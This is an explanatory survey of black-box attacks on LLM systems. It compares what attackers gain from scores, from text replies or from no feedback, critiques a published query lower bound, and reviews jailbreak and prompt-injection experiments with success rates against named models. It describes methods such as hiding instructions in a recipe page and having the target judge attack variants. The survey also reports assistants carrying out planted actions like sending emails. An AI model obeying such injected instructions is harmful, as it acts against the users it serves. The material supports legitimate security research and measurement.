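# Black-box attacks on LLM systems: what attackers gain from scores, from responses alone, and from no feedback

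## What an attacker can see when querying an LLM system

A large language model (LLM) writes text one token at a time, where a token is about the size of a short word. Companies build these models into chatbots, search tools and agents that send email or run code. Attackers look for inputs that make these systems do something the operator or user does not want. Many attackers have only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see some output but cannot see the model's weights (the learned numbers inside it) or its internal state, so they send an input, look at what comes back, and try again.

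An attacker who queries an LLM system can get back a score that shows how close the attempt came to succeeding, only the system's reply, or nothing. Anyone who tests the security of an LLM system has to assume one of these cases, and the result may depend on which one they assume.

Security researchers record their assumptions about an attacker in a threat model. For a black-box attack, it should state the attacker's goal, what they know about the system, which inputs they may send, what feedback they receive, and their query budget, the number of queries they may send to the target.

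The two attacks that matter most here differ in which inputs the attacker controls. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes attackers who can query a model directly from attackers who can only change a document or web page that the model will read later. In a jailbreak, which belongs to the first group, a user writes an input that gets the model to produce what its safety rules forbid. For example, if a homework helper for children must never swear, a pupil who words a request so that it swears has jailbroken it. Prompt injection, as the term is used here, belongs to the second group (NIST calls it "indirect" prompt injection). A third party places instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. For example, the owner of a recipe page might add a line asking AI assistants to recommend the owner's cookbook. The injection has worked if an assistant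 summarises the page for a reader and recommends the cookbook.

The pupil sees every reply. The recipe author, by default, sees none of them.

### One failed attempt at three levels of access

Take the recipe author's first try, and suppose it fails.

Under **score access**, each query returns a number that measures how close the attempt came to success. The author gets 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, rewrites the line, and gets 0.08. Both attempts failed, since neither summary mentions a cookbook, but the author now knows which version to keep. An attacker with scores can keep trying variants and selecting those that score higher until the budget runs out.

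Under **response-only access**, each query returns only the final output, such as text, an action or a refusal, without a score. The author gives the same assistant the recipe page, and it replies that it will not add advertising. Two such refusals are hard to rank, but the wording shows that the assistant detected the line and treated it as an advertisement, which a score of 0.05 does not show. The author could ask a second model to grade the refusal from 0 to 1, but this would still be response-only access because the grade adds no new information from the target.

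The least informative form of response-only access is a single yes-or-no signal, where the author learns only whether the plug appeared. All failures look the same, so until a version works, the author has no reason to prefer one to another.

Under **no-feedback access**, the attacker sees nothing from the target before the real attempt. For example, an attacker might publish a web page that readers' assistants summarise, but never see the summaries. The attacker can still practise on a different assistant and hope that the result carries over to the target, an effect researchers call transfer.

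The level of access depends on the attacker's situation as much as on the product. A recipe author who opens an account with an assistant has response-only access, while one who cannot open an account has no-feedback access to the same assistant.

### Why a score of 0.05 need not mean a 5% chance

Scores for LLMs often come from the model's own probabilities, and it is easy to mix up three different numbers.

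The smallest unit is a token's log-probability, the logarithm of the probability the model gives that token after the text so far. A probability of 0.9 has a natural logarithm of about −0.105, and a probability of 1 has a logarithm of 0.

A whole action, such as a sentence or a command to send an email, takes many tokens, and the model has to produce all of them. Its probability is the product of the token probabilities, each one conditional on the tokens before it. If the cookbook plug is twenty tokens long and each has a probability of 0.9, then

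$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

or, in logarithms, 20 × −0.105 ≈ −2.1. An attacker who looked only at the first token would see 0.9 and think the job nearly done. In fact the model writes that exact plug about one time in eight.

The attacker cares most about the success probability, the chance that a given input makes the system do what the attacker wants. It can be higher than 0.12, because other wordings of the plug would serve just as well. It can also be lower, because the system may contain more than the model. Suppose the other wordings add 0.18, for a total of 0.30, and an output filter then deletes half of all plugs. The success probability is then 0.15, and the attacker can't read it directly from any log-probability. NIST describes a common shortcut in which the attacker searches for inputs that make the reply open with an agreeable word, since this "may indicate compliance". This shortcut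 has the same weakness, because a model can open agreeably and then decline.

The success probability and the log-probabilities differ most when a system always picks the most likely token. The same input then gives the same reply every time, so the success probability is either 0 or 1, while the log-probabilities still shift a little with each rewording. An attacker who sees only a long run of identical refusals can't detect these shifts. The two measures are closest in decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each. To help an attacker keep the better of two variants, a score doesn't have to be a probability, as long as it ranks the variants in roughly the right order.

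### The same levels in older work on classifiers

Researchers studied this problem years earlier in classifiers, which assign each input one of a fixed set of labels. An attacker alters a picture slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. A score-based attack uses the confidence values that the classifier returns with its labels, while a decision-based attack uses only the final label.

In 2017 most attacks needed either scores or full knowledge of the model. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) argued in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that real applications rarely expose scores, and they introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs only the label. It starts from an input that the classifier already gets wrong, usually a heavily distorted one, and tries small random changes that bring it closer to the original image, keeping those that leave the label wrong. On one standard image classifier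 its median distortion was 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, within the range of three attacks that used full knowledge of the model (1.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁶). The attack has to start from a success, which is easy to find for images because random noise or any photograph of the desired class will do, but a jailbreaker who has seen only refusals has no successful prompt to start from.

The value of scores is easier to see in attacks on text. In *Learning to Attack*, Zang, Hou and colleagues (2020) divided attacks on text classifiers into gradient-based ones, which need the model's internals, score-based ones, decision-based ones, and blind ones, which use no knowledge of the target. Their own attack swaps words and learns from the results. With scores, the reward for each swap is the drop in the correct label's probability, so the attack can learn even from swaps that fail. Without scores, every failed swap could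 be given the same fixed penalty, but they expected this to perform poorly. They therefore trained the attack on a stand-in model whose scores they could see, then applied what it had learned to the target. Even with scores, an attack can take many queries. One earlier score-based attack that they cite needed more than 2,000 on average for each success.

The most complete review of the field is *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), in which Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) cover 164 attacks on image classifiers. They sorted the attacks first by whether the attacker may query the target before the final attempt, and then by what each query returns: the label alone, confidence values for the few most likely labels, or confidence values for every label. They also recorded what data the attacker starts with. Only one published attack was explicitly designed for the case where queries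 return confidence values for just the few most likely labels, although they considered this case the most likely for deployed classifiers. So they built a stronger attack for it and tested it with up to 100,000 queries, where the attacker could see the top label's confidence. An existing attack that used only the label beat it over most of that range.

In principle, extra information cannot hurt an attacker, who can always ignore it. But comparisons between published attacks reflect how much effort researchers have put into each setting as well as how useful the information is. This is a reason to distrust any ranking of access levels based on a single pair of attacks.

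Score-based attacks correspond to score access, and blind attacks to no-feedback access. Decision-based attacks correspond loosely to response-only access, because a label is much closer to a bare yes-or-no signal than to a paragraph of text from a chatbot.

The term "black-box" covers all of these levels of access, so readers have to check the description of an experiment to learn what the attacker saw. Brendel and colleagues had already complained that "oracle", a rival term, did not convey what information an attack uses. For LLMs, the labels now contradict one another. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) classifies an attacker who sees the model's output probabilities but not its weights as black-box, in a separate setting from one who sees only the generated output. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues,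 2026) calls the same attacker "gray-box". So does *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023), which keeps "black-box" for attacks that need no information about the target. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) classifies attacks that use logits, the raw values behind the probabilities, as "white-box". Papers also disagree about transfer. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) treats it as a black-box method and notes that another survey gives it a category of its own.

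### Attack success rate

Most results in this field are attack success rates: the share of attempts or test cases in which the attacker's goal is met, under a stated success rule. The name suggests a share of attacks. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out, it is usually a share of goals. The tester takes a list of, say, 100 forbidden requests, makes several attempts at each, and counts a request as broken if any attempt succeeds. More attempts therefore raise the rate even when the attack gets no better. If each attempt at a request has an independent success probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

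$$1-(1-p)^K$$

and Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of a 1% chance that becomes about 60% over 90 attempts.

The formula applies to one request at a time and gives wrong results when applied to an average over requests. Suppose attacks on one system always succeed for 20 of 100 requests and never for the other 80, while attacks on a second system succeed one time in five for every request. Both systems have a single-attempt success rate of 20%. With fifty attempts per request, the first is still at 20% and the second is at nearly 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this difference in Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Under most of the sampling settings they tried, the single-attempt rate stayed near 20%, but the rate over 49 attempts rose as the settings made replies more random, because more requests went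 from no chance of success to a small one.

Some reported comparisons are misleading because the methods had unequal budgets. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for a rival. The study had used the best of 392 responses per request for its own method but only one response for the rival. With 392 responses, a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 0.98 probability of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a Llama 2 model fifty times each and reached a success rate of 0.83. In an earlier comparison, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 0.88 on that model, though with a different judge.

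A shared budget removes this unfairness, but which attack ranks higher can still depend on the budget chosen. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines the attack success rate as the share of requests broken within a given number of calls to the target, and plots it call by call. At 5 calls, an attack that uses a second model to improve its inputs had a rate of 60.5%, compared with 43.5% for one that samples random variants. At 100 calls, the random-variant attack was ahead, 96.0% to 91.5%.

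The rule for counting successes can change the reported success rate even more than the budget does. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate requests into less widely used languages, in 150 combinations of request and model. A keyword rule, which counts any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success, gave a rate of 96.0%. A model that judged whether the reply was specific and convincing gave 2.7%. They read 50 of the final replies from one target and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. A fairly accurate judge can also mislead. In a worked example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each truly fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from both. The expected measured rates are still 0.60 and 0.46, because the judge tends to overcount failures on one system and undercount them on the other.

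The same attack on the same model can succeed at very different rates depending on the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. Park and colleagues kept the attack text unchanged and varied only the system prompt, assigning the model different personalities. The success rate rose from 2% to 58% against one Llama 2 model and fell from 54% to 2% for another pairing of model and attack. These were ordinary prompts, not written with safety in mind.

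Suppose an attacker who sees scores has a success rate of 80%, and one who sees only responses has a success rate of 40%. We can attribute the difference to the scores only if both attacked the same configuration of the same system, with the same requests, query budget and success rule, and the second attacker made a serious attempt to use the responses.

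## Theory: how much each query reveals

An attacker who refines an input by trying variants has to find out which ones succeed more often. Suppose one variant succeeds 2% of the time and another 5%. If the target returns the success probability, the attacker can send each variant once and keep the second. If the target returns only outcomes, the attacker has to send each variant many times and count the successes.

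A standard formula gives the number of replies needed per variant:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 keeps the risk of seeing a difference where none exists to 5% (in a two-sided test), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With the two rates filled in,

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0196+0.0475)}{0.0009} \approx 585$$

So two queries that return probabilities can replace 1,170 that return outcomes. *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample-size calculations, uses a slightly different version of the formula, which gives about 588 queries per variant.

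Attackers can accept more mistakes than statisticians do. About 55 replies per variant are enough to pick the better one roughly four times in five. An attacker who needs only one success has no reason to compare the variants, because after 585 replies each, the weaker one would have succeeded about 12 times and the stronger one about 29 times.

Ranking variants matters more to an attacker who needs an input that works reliably, such as a recipe author who practises on their own account before publishing the page. It also matters when every variant nearly always fails. If two variants succeed 0.02% and 0.05% of the time, the same test would take about 61,000 replies per variant, while an attacker who had both exact probabilities could simply compare them.

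These figures assume that the attacker learns only whether each attempt worked. A refusal that includes reasons reveals more information. Researchers measure this information in bits so that they can compare different signals.

### Mutual information

One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. An event with probability $p$ has an uncertainty, or entropy, of

$$h(p) = p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

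bits, which is largest at even odds and falls to zero when the outcome is certain. The mutual information between a signal $Z$ and an unknown $T$ is the average amount by which seeing $Z$ reduces the uncertainty about $T$:

$$I(Z;T) = H(T) - H(T \mid Z)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the entropy of $T$ before observing $Z$, and $H(T \mid Z)$ is the entropy that remains afterwards. Suppose $T$ is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. A signal that is always right carries 1 bit about $T$, one that is right 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits, and one that is right 55% of the time carries 0.007 bits.

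The mutual information between a signal and the answer to a question can't exceed the initial uncertainty about the answer, so a signal about a yes-or-no question carries at most 1 bit. If the attacker already knows that only 2% of inputs succeed, learning with certainty whether the next one succeeds provides just 0.14 bits on average.

### A proposed minimum number of queries

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, used mutual information to calculate how fast any attacker could succeed. In their framework $Z$ is everything the attacker observes from one query: the answer text, and perhaps the token probabilities or the model's visible reasoning, which is the working that some models write out before they answer. $T$ is the property the attacker wants to know, such as whether a jailbreak works or what a hidden system prompt contains. They claim that to bring the probability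 of failure down to $\varepsilon$, any attacker needs at least

$$N \ge \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I(Z;T)}$$

queries. If each query leaks half a bit and the attacker wants a failure rate of 0.1%, the formula gives 20 queries. Halving the leak doubles that to 40, and so does tightening the failure rate to one in a million.

In the proof, the attacker makes $N$ queries and then guesses $T$, with at most probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how much uncertainty about $T$ can remain when guesses are that accurate, so the queries must have supplied the rest of the information. No single input can leak more than $I_{\max}$ bits, so $N$ queries supply at most $N \times I_{\max}$. Kaneko and Baldwin conclude that $N \times I_{\max}$ must be at least $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$.

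They also argue that an attacker can reach this minimum, up to a constant factor, with a sequential probability ratio test. After each reply, the attacker calculates how many times more likely that reply is if $T$ is "yes" than if it is "no", and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. The attacker stops when the total favours one answer strongly enough. If the signal is right 55% of the time and the attacker accepts a 1% error rate, the attacker stops when one answer is 23 replies ahead, which takes about 225 queries on average. The required lead grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, and each reply adds the same amount to the lead on average, so the number of queries also grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

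### Where the proof goes wrong

The last step of the lower bound does not follow. For a yes-or-no $T$ with even odds, Fano's inequality gives

$$N \times I_{\max} \ge 1 - h(\varepsilon)$$

as Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, set out. The right-hand side can't exceed 1 bit, however small $\varepsilon$ gets. The printed proof correctly notes that the uncertainty left over is less than $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, then concludes that the queries must supply at least $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits. An upper limit on what remains has turned into a lower limit on what the attacker has learned.

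| Error allowed | Bits needed, by the printed theorem | Bits needed, by Fano's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.53 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.92 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001% | 19.9 | 1.00 |

A counterexample shows that the theorem is false, as well as badly proved. Suppose $T$ is the result of a fair coin toss and every reply contains the correct result. Each query leaks exactly 1 bit, and the attacker needs only one query for zero error. The formula would instead require 10 queries for an error rate of 0.1% and infinitely many for an error rate of zero.

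The formula also overshoots for imperfect signals. The paper's appendix assumes that every reply is possible whatever $T$ is, and a signal that is wrong once in 10,000 times meets that assumption. One query then gives an error rate of 0.01%, but the formula requires 14 queries for that rate. With a signal that is right 55% of the time and a target error rate of 1%, the formula gives a minimum of about 920 queries, but a simple majority vote needs about 540.

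The NeurIPS 2025 version of *Bits Leaked per Query*, available on OpenReview, has the same gap. In it, Kaneko and Baldwin moved an assumption about independence between queries so that it applies only where $T$ has many possible values or is continuous. They did not change the steps from Fano's inequality to $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, and the coin-toss counterexample applies to both versions.

A smaller problem is that the definition of $I_{\max}$ uses the attacker's uncertainty before the first query. An adaptive attacker picks later inputs after the odds have shifted, when some inputs may leak more. Scarlett and Cevher warn about this when they give the adaptive version of the bound. Taking the maximum over all possible odds as well as all inputs would fix it.

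The appendix makes a different mistake in the sequential test by labelling the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence "mutual information". The KL divergence measures how different the replies look when $T$ is "yes" and when it is "no", and it determines the test's speed. When "yes" and "no" are equally likely, the divergence is always at least twice the mutual information, so the test is faster than claimed and the upper bound still holds.

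Correct lower bounds with a $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ term do exist, and they divide by a KL divergence. Berlin, Nakiboğlu and colleagues, in *A Simple Converse of Burnashev's Reliability Function*, prove one for yes-or-no questions where each transmission may depend on earlier replies. For even odds it can be written as

$$E[N] \ge \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon) - \ln 8}{C_1}$$

where $E[N]$ is the average number of queries and $C_1$ is the largest KL divergence between the replies to any two inputs. For the always-correct signal $C_1$ is infinite, so the bound allows a single query, as it should. Mutual information can't play this role because it stops at 1 bit, however close to perfect the signal gets.

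The attacker's problem of choosing between variants is closer to A/B testing, which compares two options by repeated sampling. *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) proves that any method which picks the better option with error probability at most $\delta$, whatever the two options are, needs on average at least $\log(1/(2.4\delta))/c$ samples, where $c$ is a quantity built from KL divergences.

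### Guessing a property and finding an input

Even a corrected theorem would address the wrong problem for most attacks. Kaneko and Baldwin define failure as not getting the desired response within $N$ queries, but their proof bounds the probability of guessing $T$ wrongly. An attacker can guess $T$ correctly and still have no jailbreak, for example by learning for certain that an input will be refused.

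An attacker can also succeed without learning anything. If each input has an independent 5% chance of working, an attacker who sends 90 inputs and never sees a reply has a 99% chance that at least one works. The formula gives an infinite number of queries here because the signal carries zero bits. The paper is inconsistent about this case. Its introduction gives roughly $1/\varepsilon$ queries without leakage, while its abstract gives a "quadratic" number. In this example, the number of queries grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, even though nothing leaks.

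A proof that turns a search into a guessing problem has to show that finding a good input would reveal the hidden fact. Scarlett and Cevher do this for a searcher seeking the lowest point of an unknown curve, who sees a noisy height and slope at each point tried. They construct two curves so that no point is nearly lowest on both. Anyone who finds a nearly lowest point has therefore identified the curve, and Fano's inequality applies. The minimum number of queries is proportional to the variance of the noise divided by the error allowed, so noisier scores require more queries.

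The same argument would work for an LLM only if there were two possible targets and no single input could break both. If one jailbreak works on both, as with jailbreaks that transfer between models, the attacker can succeed without learning which target they face.

In the search problem, the number of attempts needed also depends on the kind of feedback. Suppose exactly one input in a list of 1,000 works. An attacker who tries them one at a time and sees only success or failure needs about 500 attempts on average. If each reply also showed whether the working input was earlier or later in the list, 10 attempts would be enough. Real scores fall between these two cases, since they help only to the extent that following higher scores brings the attacker closer to an input that works.

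### The measured query costs

The experiments in *Bits Leaked per Query* do not depend on the proof. Kaneko and Baldwin tested seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. They tried to extract hidden system prompts, jailbreak the models, and recover text that the models had been trained to forget. An extracted prompt or recovered text counted as a success if it closely matched the original, and a jailbreak counted if a safety classifier flagged the reply as harmful.

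The attacker saw the answer text alone, the text with logits, the text with the model's reasoning, or all three. Two adaptive attacks used what the model returned to choose the next variant, and one non-adaptive attack sent paraphrases of the same request until one worked. Each attack could send at most 2,000 queries.

The headline query counts are about a thousand with answer text alone, about a hundred with logits added, and a few dozen with visible reasoning. Visible reasoning is still response-only access, yet it helped attackers more than the logits did, plausibly because it shows which part of a request led to the refusal. Controlled comparisons have also found cases where text alone did as well as log-probabilities.

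These numbers are approximate. In its conclusion, the October preprint reports that the median number of queries needed for a jailbreak fell "from thousands of queries to tens", but attacks were capped at 2,000 queries, so one that needed 5,000 would be recorded as a failure or undercounted. The results section describes the reduction from revealing both logits and reasoning as roughly tenfold, which is smaller than a drop from a thousand to a few dozen.

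The comparisons also differed in ways other than what the attacker could see. One of the adaptive attacks ranks its variants by token probabilities. When the attacker had only text, it estimated them by sampling replies, as in the 2% and 5% example. If those samples counted as queries, part of the gap between a thousand queries and a hundred comes from the sampling, and an attack designed for text might have avoided those extra queries. To make reasoning visible, Kaneko and Baldwin prompted GPT-4o mini and the OLMo models to reason step by step, which can change how a model answers as well as what it shows.

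They then plotted the number of queries against the estimated leakage, both on logarithmic scales. If doubling the leakage halves the queries, the points lie on a line with a slope of −1. For adaptive attacks, the slopes ran from −0.97 to −1.03 across the seven models. For the non-adaptive attack, which ignores the leaked information, they ran from −0.32 to 0.26, so more leakage did little to reduce the number of queries needed. The text describes all seven adaptive slopes as statistically indistinguishable from −1, with p-values above 0.05, but the table gives 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1. The discrepancy is small because each value in the table is the smallest from several regressions, so one or two low values are expected.

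A slope of −1 supports the inverse relation between leakage and queries. It does not test the $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ part of the formula, because the regression varies the leakage and not the error rate. The slope could also have another cause. An easily broken model yields more successes, which lowers the number of queries and, when successes are rare, also raises the entropy of the success label. Leakage could then rise as queries fall even if the attacker made no use of the signal. The flat slopes for the non-adaptive attack are evidence against this explanation, because if it were correct, that attack should show the same pattern.

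The leakage figures are harder to interpret. Kaneko and Baldwin compute $T$ from the model's reply, for example by running the safety classifier on it. An attacker who has the full reply already has all the information needed to determine $T$, so for the same replies, adding logits or reasoning can't increase the true mutual information. Their estimates increased because they came from a model trained to relate each signal to success, and a higher estimate may mean only that success was easier for that model to detect.

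The three estimation methods they used also each give a lower bound on the true leakage, and they took the largest to be conservative. If that estimate is still too low, the calculated minimum number of queries will be too high, and a defender could overestimate how many queries an attack needs. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the university where both researchers work, acknowledges that the estimates are approximations and omit other leaks, such as response times.

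### What a provider can still calculate

MBZUAI proposes using the formula to cap the number of queries, based on the measured bits leaked per query, so that an attack stays out of reach. Without the theorem, that cap offers much less protection. For a leak of half a bit per query and an error rate of 0.1%, the formula gives a minimum of 20 queries, but Fano's inequality guarantees only 2. The paper also advises keeping leakage below 1 bit per query, but this doesn't help when $T$ is a success label, since a yes-or-no label can't leak more than 1 bit.

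The theory is more useful for protecting a secret with many possible values, such as a system prompt. If there are $K$ equally likely possibilities and each query leaks at most $I$ bits, a correct argument in Kaneko and Baldwin gives

$$N \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1}{I}$$

An attacker who learns half a bit per query needs at least 38 queries to identify a secret with about a million possible values at a 1% error rate. The minimum grows with the size of the secret but barely changes with the accuracy the attacker wants. It also depends on the worst reply the model might give, because a model that prints its system prompt in full leaks the whole secret in one query.

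## Controlled comparisons of scores and text on the same model

An attacker who sees only text can estimate token probabilities by sampling replies, as in one of Kaneko and Baldwin's attacks. The attacker can also ask the target to judge the variants in writing. *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks that use these written judgments with attacks guided by log-probabilities on the same models.

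The text-only attack tries a variant, has the target compare it in writing with the current best, and keeps whichever the target rates as closer to the goal. It uses no second model to guide the search. The score-based attack keeps whichever variant has the better log-probability. The baseline is how often the input succeeded before either attack had improved it.

Zhang and colleagues tested prompt injection on 56 cases adapted from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant with access to tools reads material containing planted instructions. An attack succeeded if the assistant carried out the planted action, such as sending an email.

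| Model (release) | Unoptimised | Log-probabilities | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 23.2% | 76.8% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | 32.1% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B (July 2024) | 42.1% | 61.4% | 75.0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 (November 2024) | 28.6% | not available | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (February 2025) | 26.8% | not available | 62.5% |

On GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the results for text and log-probabilities differ by one case. On Llama-3.1-70B, text did better by 13.6 percentage points, but this could be due to chance. If we treat the two runs as independent, the 95% interval runs from 3 points in favour of log-probabilities to 31 points in favour of text. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives an interval from 18 points in favour of log-probabilities to 14 in favour of text. These results give no sign that scores help more than text, but with 56 cases a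 moderate difference could go undetected. In the Llama row, 42.1% and 61.4% correspond to 24 and 35 cases out of 57, not 56.

Anthropic's API did not return log-probabilities, so the Claude rows don't measure how much scores would have added. The attack still improved without scores, with successes rising from 16 to 31 on Haiku 3.5 and from 15 to 35 on Sonnet 3.7.

The increase from the unoptimised column overstates what feedback contributes, because both guided attacks also made many more attempts. Zhang and colleagues did not test a condition that tried as many variants at random. The rows are also hard to compare because GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 3.5 had a protective system prompt, while the other models ran with their default safety settings.

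The jailbreak tests used 50 harmful requests from a standard list and a budget of 200 queries, and other models judged whether the replies were harmful.

| Model (release) | Unoptimised | Log-probabilities | Text only | Mean queries, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (June 2024) | 0% | not available | 100% | 12.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (July 2024) | 8% | 100% | 100% | 32.4 |
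| Llama-3.1-70B (July 2024) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 15.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini (April 2025) | 28% | 56% | 98% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 0% | not available | 40% | 79.3 |

On three of the four models that offered log-probabilities, both attacks succeeded on every request, so those results can't show which kind of feedback is more useful. Query counts might have shown a difference between the attacks, but the table includes them only for the attack that used text.

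GPT-4.1 mini is the exception. The attack using log-probabilities succeeded on 28 of the 50 requests and the attack using text succeeded on 49, a difference far too large to be chance. However, the score-based attack was a re-run of an earlier published method, so the two attacks may have differed in their search methods as well as their feedback.

The newest model in the table, from May 2025, was also the most resistant. These success rates are therefore weak evidence of how vulnerable the models of late 2026 are.

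### Why a written judgement can match a log-probability

Zhang and colleagues measured how coarse a model's written judgements are compared with its numerical scores. They used Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from Alibaba that reads text and images, where they could also see the true log-probabilities. They ran a score-guided attack that altered a photograph step by step, and at each step asked the model to rate its confidence about what the photograph showed. The ratings were nearly always 0, 5 or 95 out of 100, too coarse to show the small improvements that such a search depends on.

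Asking the model which of two pictures came closer to the goal worked better, and its answers agreed on average with the log-probabilities. It accepted a worse picture as an improvement only when the two were nearly equal. More often it missed a real improvement, which uses up the attacker's queries but doesn't send the search in the wrong direction. A series of these yes-or-no answers ranks the variants.

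This can take far fewer replies than counting outcomes, which took about 585 per variant in the earlier example. If the target can identify the better variant, a few comparisons could be enough.

A log-probability is precise, but it may not show whether a jailbreak is working. The score-based jailbreak raised the probability that the reply would begin with agreement. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this triggered GPT-4.1 mini's defences, while a request to compare two inputs looked harmless, but they did not test this explanation.

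*ECHO* (2026) provides more direct evidence that an agreeable opening is a poor objective for an attack. It tested 100 requests on Llama-2-7B, a model from July 2023, keeping the search and the budget fixed and changing only how the attack scored each variant. Scoring variants by the log-probability of an agreeable opening did about a third as well as scoring the harmfulness of the whole reply, even though only the log-probability required access to the model's internals.

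The whole-reply scorer needs only the target's text, so this is still response-only access. Its designers had calibrated it against stronger models' judgements of harm, which probably helped it in a test that counts harmful replies. A scorer that instead counted relevant words in the reply did only slightly better than random numbers, because a reply can use the vocabulary of a harmful request without giving usable instructions.

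### Images, weak models and refusals

On images, attacks that use scores usually beat attacks that use text by a wide margin. Zhang and colleagues took 57 photographs that all the target models recognised, and tried to alter each one almost invisibly until the model no longer recognised its subject. Each attack could make 1,000 queries. They ran each attack from the original photograph and again from a version already altered to fool other, freely available models (a "transferred start" in the table).

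| Model | Text only | Log-probabilities | Text, transferred start | Log-probabilities, transferred start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.3% | 93.0% | 66.6% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.0% | 96.5% | 71.9% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.4% | 82.5% | 77.2% | 92.9% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 26.3% | 45.6% | 71.9% | 84.2% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 28.1% | 10.5% | 70.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 87.7% | 94.7% | 98.2% |

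Attacks that started from the original photographs did better with log-probabilities on five of the six models, by 19 to 88 percentage points. Llama-3.2-90B was the exception, for no obvious reason. A plausible explanation for the overall pattern is that each step changes the picture so little that a model often misses the difference when it has to describe it in words, even though the log-probability changes.

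Text guidance also depends on the target's ability to compare the pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-3B always chose the first picture, even when the researchers swapped the order, so its answers gave no information about which was better. Text guidance failed on all the Qwen and Llama models at the harder task of making the model identify a particular wrong object, where log-probabilities produced some successes.

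Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable to this attack. The Qwen results support this conclusion, since text-only success rose from 5.3% to 47.4% as the models got larger, while success with log-probabilities did not rise overall. The Claude results support it less clearly. On images, text guidance worked on 45.6% of photographs against Haiku 3.5, the smallest Claude model they tested, compared with 14.0% against Sonnet 3.7 and 26.3% against Opus 4. Sonnet 4 resisted 30 of the 50 jailbreak requests, while its predecessor Sonnet 3.5 resisted none. A model that is better at comparing inputs may also be better at recognising that the comparison is part of an attack.

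Refusals can completely deprive an attacker of a written signal for one type of attack but not for another on the same model. GPT-4o mini consistently declined to compare jailbreak inputs. It does not appear in the jailbreak table, so the near-perfect rates there leave out a known failure. The same model did answer comparisons about prompt injections, where the text-only attack reached 87.5%.

### Stated confidence compared with labels alone

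Earlier in 2025, Formento, Foo and Ng used a model's stated confidence to guide attacks on classification (*Confidence Elicitation*). Their attack replaces words with synonyms, keeping the replacements that lower the model's stated confidence in its current label, until the model gives the wrong label. They compared it with attacks that see only the label, using 500 inputs from each of three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news stories by topic, and answering yes-or-no questions that need some reasoning.

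The targets were Llama-3-8B (April 2024) and Mistral-7B (the May 2024 version). In all six combinations of model and task, attacks that used stated confidence had a higher success rate than the best label-only attack, by 2 to 16 percentage points. The largest gain was on the yes-or-no questions with Llama, where the success rate rose from 29.7% to 45.7%. Successful attacks also took fewer queries when they used stated confidence. For Llama on film reviews, the average was about 26, compared with 83 for the more efficient of the two optimised label-only attacks.

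A smaller test on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o found the same pattern at lower success rates. On film reviews, the rate rose from 5.3% to 14.6%. The percentages imply about 100 inputs per task, so the difference is between 5 successes and 14.

Stated confidence was useful, though inexact. Across the two smaller models and three tasks, it differed from actual accuracy by an average of 5 to 15 percentage points. As with Zhang and colleagues' ratings, a single number worked less well. On the yes-or-no questions, replacing a combination of several verbal confidence levels with one numerical rating cut Llama's success rate from 45.7% to 25.9%. Formento and colleagues also estimated confidence by sampling 20 replies to the same input. These estimates were about as good overall, but an attack using them would need 20 queries per variant.

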